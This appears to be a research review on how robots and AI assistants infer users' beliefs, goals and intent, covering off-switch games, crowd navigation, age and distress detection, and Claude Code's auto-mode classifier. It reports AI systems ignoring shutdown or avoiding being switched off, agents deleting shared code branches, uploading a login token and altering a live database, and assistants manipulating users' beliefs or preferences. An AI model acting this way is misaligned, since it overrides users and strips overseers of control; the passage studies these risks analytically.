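Hand-built models also have trouble with unfamiliar users. The informed baseline identified 94% of destinations from complete walks because the simulator followed the rule built into the baseline. Someone who takes a longer route through the park breaks that rule. Doering and colleagues argue that such assumptions rarely hold outside controlled settings, and earlier results support this. Sequential Inverse Plan Search, for example, identified only about half the goals of a planner that gave up sooner than expected. The exact flight assistant lost more accuracy with real people than the language models trained to imitate it did.

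Some trained systems have transferred to new people. Fine-tuning a model on some readers' reactions made its predictions about new readers of the same news site more accurate and better calibrated. The Minecraft assistant, which was trained with a simulated builder, helped real players, and *MindZero* helped students with household tasks.

These results are good evidence that a network can apply what it learns about some people's preferences and goals to other people in a similar setting. None tested whether the system noticed that a new person was mistaken about something. In the closest test, with the walkers, the network predicted new people's destinations well but estimated their beliefs poorly.

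### Telling a shortcut from an ordinary error

The clearest test is to create cases where the cue and the belief disagree, like the caffeine and sugar rows in the cupboard table, and compare them with cases where they agree. A network that occasionally fails to track what a person has seen should make mistakes in both kinds of case. If it is wrong 10% of the time regardless of the cue, the chance that it gets eight or more of ten conflicting cases wrong is less than one in a million. Ten conflicting cases can therefore reveal a network that relies entirely on the cue. Partial reliance is harder to detect, because reliably distinguishing a 30% error rate from a 10% error rate would take about 60 cases of each kind.

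The conflicting cases may be harder, so a designer should also test people on them. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) asked models to act in ways that would give someone else a particular belief. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about one-sixth as high when the belief had to be false. For example, if it succeeded with 80% of true beliefs, it would succeed with about 40% of false ones. People also found the false beliefs harder to create, so some of the difference may come from the difficulty of the task rather than from a shortcut.

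When a model fails, researchers can locate the gap by adding one step of the reasoning at a time, as Pi and colleagues did. If a single sentence such as "she recognizes what is inside" fixes most of the errors, the model could probably do the rest of the reasoning. Changing the instruction can similarly show that the model understood the belief but answered a different question.

A designer may be able to read a belief from a network's activity even if the belief doesn't affect what the network does. Editing the network's internal estimate of the belief tests whether the network uses it. Steele and colleagues' models passed this test, since their answers changed as predicted. The walker network largely failed it, because changing its estimate to show the destination as "closed" barely changed its prediction.

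In a real home, nobody can edit the user's beliefs directly, but the robot can tell her something. Doering and colleagues suggest using announcements this way, for example by checking whether predicted routes change after people hear that a service is disrupted. A robot could do the same on mornings when someone has moved the coffee to a new cupboard while the user was out. On a random half of those mornings, it tells her about the move before she enters the kitchen. A network that tracks her beliefs should predict that she will go to the new cupboard when she has been told and the old one when she hasn't. A network that relies on her habits will predict the old cupboard every time.

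## When wrong inferences about users become a safety problem

If a robot wrongly assumes that its user knows the coffee has moved, she loses a few seconds opening an empty cupboard. The same kind of mistake can do lasting damage when an assistant deletes files, flies past someone's head or decides whether a user is in danger. A small error can do more damage than a large one if only the small one changes what the assistant does.

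### When an error changes the decision

Suppose a software agent is clearing disk space and finds a folder of old drafts. Deleting the folder saves the user ten minutes if she wants it gone and wastes thirty if she doesn't. Asking her takes one minute, and she always answers correctly. If p is the probability that she wants it gone, deleting saves her 10p − 30(1 − p) minutes on average, and asking saves her 10p − 1.

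| Probability that she wants it gone | Value of deleting | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.90 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.96 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| 0.97 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 8.9 |

Deleting without asking becomes the better choice when the probability reaches about 0.967. If the right probability is 0.8 and the agent believes 0.96, its estimate is badly calibrated but harmless, because it asks either way. If it believes 0.99, it deletes the folder, expecting to save her 9.6 minutes. The true expected saving is 2 minutes for deleting and 7 for asking, so she loses five minutes on average because of its overconfidence. Too much doubt does far less harm here. An agent that believes 0.8 when the right probability is 0.99 asks an unnecessary question, and she loses 0.7 minutes on average.

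In general, the agent should skip the question only if the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the loss from a wrong action, is smaller than the loss from asking. If the folder held work that would take 3,000 minutes to redo and asking took one minute, that chance would have to be below one in 3,000. A designer would need about 9,000 similar cases without an error to be 95% confident of that. Any of the earlier sources of overconfidence, such as an inflated β or a sampler that has dropped a goal, can push the agent's estimate below this threshold when the true chance is above it.

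### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used the same reasoning to ask when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know U, the value of the action to her, where switching off has a value of zero.

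A rational person stops the robot only when the action would be bad for her. Waiting therefore gives the robot all of the good outcomes and none of the bad ones, and its advantage over the best alternative is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over what the robot believes about U. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. In the folder example, if asking were free, Δ would be 8 − 2 = 6 minutes at a probability of 0.8 and 9.9 − 9.6 = 0.3 minutes at 0.99. That is why a one-minute question is worth asking in the first case but not in the second. A robot that is certain about U gains nothing by waiting, and if it also thinks she might stop it by mistake, it has a reason to disable the switch.

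The argument is for calibrated uncertainty, not for as much doubt as possible. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the robot less certain than its evidence warranted, it waited more readily but did less for the person, and this loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

### Objections to the off-switch argument

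The game's main result assumes that the person decides correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, as a counterexample, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an assistant can mishear a correct answer. Suppose the only drawback of asking about the folder is that the answer the agent receives is sometimes wrong. At a probability of 0.8, asking is still better than deleting if up to 43% of answers are wrong. At 0.99, asking is better only if fewer than 3% are. A more confident assistant will therefore decide against asking at a much lower error rate.

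Users may also lack information that the assistant has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a user who wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether its code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has the following values:

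| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?", the user should say yes only on version 2.0, which gives an average value of 1. If it runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. So even a perfectly rational user is better off with an assistant that sometimes runs code without asking.

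A more informative question removes this problem. If the assistant says "This code works only on version 2.0. Shall I run it?", the user can approve exactly the two good combinations, and the average is 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that two partial fixes, giving the user more information and allowing limited communication, can make the best assistant defer less often.

*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions that would together guarantee an assistant of this kind shuts down whenever an attentive person would want it to. One condition is that the assistant knows everything the person has observed, which is seldom true of a household robot.

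The argument also assumes that the assistant has the right model of what people might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. In one example, a programming error gives the robot a 10% chance of having the wrong sign in its reward function. Half of the faulty robots ignore an instruction to shut down and cause a loss of 50. That lowers the average result by 2.5, more than the game can ever earn. Programming the robot to obey every shutdown instruction, whatever it has inferred, makes a positive result possible again, though a faulty robot may still avoid situations in which the button works. Carey concludes that safety should rest on a small module that engineers can verify, because nobody can verify an entire model of human preferences.

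Neth's other main objection applies directly to approximate inference. The proof that waiting never hurts assumes that the person's answer is free information, but only an agent certain that it will update exactly by Bayes' rule should always accept free information. Real assistants only approximate Bayes' rule, and if an agent has any chance of updating wrongly, there is some situation in which it should refuse to learn. Such situations need not be common, though. In the folder example, asking is worth five minutes more than deleting, and a small error in processing the answer wouldn't cancel that advantage.

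The article *Problem of fully updated deference*, on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, concerns much more capable systems. Such a system might reason that it could avoid being switched off, study people until it had learned what they want, and then pursue that without them. If its initial assumptions would lead it to the wrong conclusion however much it learned, its early uncertainty would give no protection. *Updated deference is not a strong argument* replies that this shouldn't count heavily against building in uncertainty, though it accepts that the approach may have other difficulties. For ordinary assistants, the objection matters most when the model leaves out the user's true goal. For example, a robot whose model doesn't include the possibility that the user wants a hot-water bottle could become certain that they want tea, and would then have no reason to ask.

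### Robots moving near people

A robot moving among people can't stop to ask each of them where they are going, but it can notice when its predictions are failing. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) treats β as a measure of how well the robot's model currently fits the person, rather than as a fixed fact about how rational she is. The robot assigns a probability to each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities after every movement the person makes. Lower values of β produce wider predictions of where she will go.

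Suppose a robot considers two values of β, 3 and 0.1, and initially treats them as equally probable. A person can step towards the door or away from it, and a step away takes one extra unit of effort. After she takes three steps towards the door, the higher β has a probability of 86%, and the robot predicts an 89% chance that her next step will also be towards the door. If she then takes two steps away, the probability of the higher β drops to 6%, and the predicted chance that her next step will be towards the door drops to 55%. The robot now has to keep clear of both directions. It can become cautious in this way without identifying why she turned around or having a complete list of her goals.

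Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone crossed the same space. They compared a drone that used the adaptive method with two that used a fixed β, one of 0.05 and the other of 10. When people walked straight to a goal that the drone knew about, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adaptive drone generally kept farther away from them and arrived sooner. When people headed for an unknown goal, the adaptive drone arrived several seconds sooner than the others while keeping a similar distance.

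The recorded walkers appeared one at a time and couldn't react to the drone. The safety calculation could also underestimate risk, because it judged a whole path by its riskiest moment. The drone rejected any position where the chance of a collision exceeded 1%, but ten moments with a 1% risk each could add up to a risk of almost 10%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to correct it.

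Replanning helps only if the predictions arrive in time. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) point out that a walking person and an approaching robot get 24 centimeters closer in a tenth of a second. They replaced the full calculation with 8,192 particles on a graphics processor. For each particle, the program samples a goal and a β, then simulates the person's next steps. Predicting ten steps for one person took 8 milliseconds. The advertised speedup of 300 times is relative to unoptimized code on an ordinary processor. Compared with optimized code on that ordinary processor, the speedup is about 29 times.

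Their robot then moved among up to five people in a room of about 50 square meters. At first it was too cautious, because the predictions covered most of the free floor. The researchers fixed this by having the robot assume that anyone standing still would not suddenly move fast. They also observed near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and people's real behavior. The study doesn't compare the particle method with another inference method in the same room, so it can't show whether a better estimate of people's goals would have prevented the near misses.

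In a newer approach, *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained network to predict where pedestrians will go, without trying to infer what they want. The program then measures how wrong its recent predictions were. It widens the predicted margin if people end up outside it more often than a chosen target allows, and shrinks it if they stay inside. This technique, called conformal calibration, doesn't require the model of the pedestrian to be right. Before each move, a separate check compares the planned path with the margins, and if the path fails, the robot looks for a slower alternative or brakes.

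The method limits how often the robot gets too close to someone, averaged over the long run. The limit is the target rate, plus a term that shrinks over time, plus the share of moments when the robot loses track of a pedestrian or finds no safe move. Because the limit applies only to the average, many of the failures could still happen within the same minute in a dense crowd.

In simulated crowds of up to 12 pedestrians, CoCoNav reached its goal in at least 80% of trials and had collisions in at most 10%. A reactive planner collided in every trial in some crowds of eight. An older conformal method rarely collided but used such wide margins that in one setting it took over 100 seconds, compared with 39 for CoCoNav, and never finished within the time limit. Each setting had only ten trials, so even zero observed collisions is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%. Guo and colleagues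 also tested the system on a four-legged robot, but their collision rates come from simulation.

The near misses are the only documented safety failures among real people in these three studies. The risk of injury is inferred from them and from the simulated collisions. The robots were small and slow, so the results are weak evidence about cars.

### Age, distress and harmful intent

Chat assistants infer facts about their users partly to decide which protections to apply. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account probably belongs to someone under 18. AlternativeTo's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT accounts* lists the model's signals, including how long the account has existed, when the person uses it, their stated age and long-term usage patterns. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the estimate can change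 over time, and an adult can be moved into the teen version after years of ordinary use. They can remove the restrictions by verifying their age.

This design limits the damage from false alarms, because an adult whom the model takes for a teenager can correct the mistake. A teenager whom it takes for an adult has little reason to report the error. The list of signals doesn't show how often either error happens. To estimate this, a designer needs the detection rate (the share of teenagers the model identifies), the false-alarm rate (the share of adults it takes for teenagers) and the share of accounts that belong to teenagers.

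The last of these numbers, the base rate, can matter more than the other two. Suppose a detector identifies 90% of cases and has a false-alarm rate of 2%. The table shows the results of checking 100,000 users for a common condition and a rare one. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Under 18 (1 in 10) | In acute distress (1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Users with the condition | 10,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 9,000 | 90 |
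| False alarms | 1,800 | 1,998 |
| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 4% |
| Missed cases | 1,000 | 10 |

The detector performs equally well in both columns, but 96% of its distress flags are wrong. It is 45 times as likely to flag someone in distress as someone who isn't, so a flag raises the probability of distress from 0.1% to only about 4%. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%.

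A flag with a 4% chance of being right can still be useful if the response is mild. Each correct flag comes with 22 false alarms, so a response is worthwhile if it helps someone in distress more than 22 times as much as it harms someone who isn't. Showing the number of a crisis line may well pass that test. Calling the police or a parent probably wouldn't, because a mistaken call can put someone in danger.

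A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, 121 of the 2,088 flags remain, and 67% of them are right. But the two checks together miss 19 of the 100 people in distress, instead of the 10 missed by the first alone. If both checks rely on the same misleading words, the second removes few false alarms.

The assumed detection rate of 90% may also be too high for distress. Users in *ThoughtTrace* left much of their dissatisfaction out of their messages, and people may hide despair more carefully than annoyance. Harmful intent is even harder to detect. A nurse, a novelist and someone planning a poisoning can ask the same question about a lethal dose, so the wording alone is weak evidence of intent. The poisoner can also learn which phrasings trigger a refusal and word the question as a novelist would. An error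 rate measured on past conversations may therefore be too low for people who are trying to avoid detection.

404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reports that OpenAI announced its age-verification plans after a wave of stories and lawsuits accusing chatbots of playing a role in teenagers' suicides. Those accusations don't establish that a wrong inference was the cause, because an assistant may recognize that someone is desperate and still answer badly. None of these sources compares how users fared under different methods of inferring distress, so linking the choice of method to these deaths would be speculation.

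### Agents that misread instructions

Software agents have caused damage by acting on something their user didn't mean. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents involving its own models. In one incident, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. In a third, an agent tried to change the structure of a live database.

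Anthropic attributes all three to an overeager model taking initiative the user hadn't intended. Only the first clearly began with a misread instruction. In the other two, the model may have understood the goal but chosen a means the user would have forbidden. Inferring the user's goal more accurately wouldn't prevent that kind of mistake unless the model also inferred the limits the user took for granted.

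Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a separate classifier program reviews actions and blocks those that seem to go beyond what the user wants. According to gu-log (2026), a technical blog, Anthropic's own tests found that the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real examples of overeager behavior. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

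The miss rate is much higher when the limits of the user's permission are unclear. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test that placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond the user's permission (81%) and blocked 20% of the permitted ones. The test's cases were chosen to be ambiguous, so this miss rate is consistent with the lower one. The results suggest that reviewing an action gives users the least protection in cases where the agent is most likely to have misunderstood them.

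Neither test measures how often agents misread instructions. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one customer found that about 10% of its sessions included at least one blocked action, but that figure includes both correct blocks and false alarms. If one action in 1,000 were overeager, only about 17% of the blocks made by a classifier with the rates from Anthropic's test would be correct. A mistaken block is far more tolerable than a false alarm about distress, because the agent can usually find another way or ask the user.

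Asking users for approval is also unreliable, because people stop reading the requests. According to Hyrax, human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier caught 89% of the same commands. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, which suggests they read plans more carefully.

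These numbers undermine the assumption behind the off-switch game. Suppose the user with the folder of drafts approves every deletion she wants and, like the testers, 86% of those she doesn't. Asking is then worth 8 − 0.86 × 6 − 1 = 1.8 minutes, slightly less than the 2 minutes for deleting without asking. A designer can't make an agent safe by having it ask about everything. The agent should save its questions for actions that are hard to undo, combine small actions into a plan, and state the fact the user is most likely to be missing, such as that the folder has no backup.

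### Manipulation and surveillance

An accurate model of users would also help someone who wants to exploit or monitor them, so better understanding does not always make users safer, as all of these cases assume it would. Suppose the kitchen robot correctly infers that the user wrongly believes the milk has run out. It can tell her that there is a carton behind the juice. A robot with a contract to sell groceries could make the same inference, say nothing about the carton, and offer to order more. Better calibration would make the second robot more effective at exploiting her mistake.

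An assistant may also gain by changing what a person wants. Neth notes that the off-switch argument excludes this possibility, and cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry that social media algorithms have an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. In the folder example, deleting without asking is worth an average of 2 minutes because 20% of users would lose 30. If the agent persuaded those users that the drafts had been worthless, and its designers scored it on how users felt afterwards, its average score would rise from 2 to 10, even though the users would still have lost their drafts. Designers can remove some of this incentive by scoring outcomes by what users wanted beforehand.

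The risk from manipulation is mostly inferred. The closest evidence comes from *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had limited success at creating false beliefs. This shows some capacity for deception, but the study doesn't test whether a more accurate model of a particular user makes deception more effective.

Faster inference predictably makes surveillance easier. A processor that takes 31 seconds to interpret an action can interpret about 2,800 actions a day. At 10 milliseconds per action, it can interpret 8.6 million, enough to follow thousands of households. Trained inference also needs less cooperation from the people it observes. *MindZero*, for example, needs only recorded actions. These features make such a method practical for a helpful robot, and would also make it practical for an employer or a police force.

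Reducing errors can mean less privacy for users. In the illustrative figures for age prediction, 1,800 adults in every 100,000 users would have to accept restrictions meant for teenagers or prove their age, in some cases with an identity document. OpenAI has described its age checks as a "privacy compromise for adults" that it considers worthwhile. Collecting more behavioral data might reduce false alarms, but it would also mean monitoring everyone more closely, including adults the model already classifies correctly.

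Making assistants worse at inference would be a poor defense, since a crude model can still support manipulation and would make more of the dangerous mistakes described above. Designers can instead limit what an assistant keeps and how it may use its inferences. For example, a household robot has to remember that its user was out of the room when someone moved the coffee tin so that it can warn her. It can delete that record as soon as she finds the tin, and it has no reason to share it.
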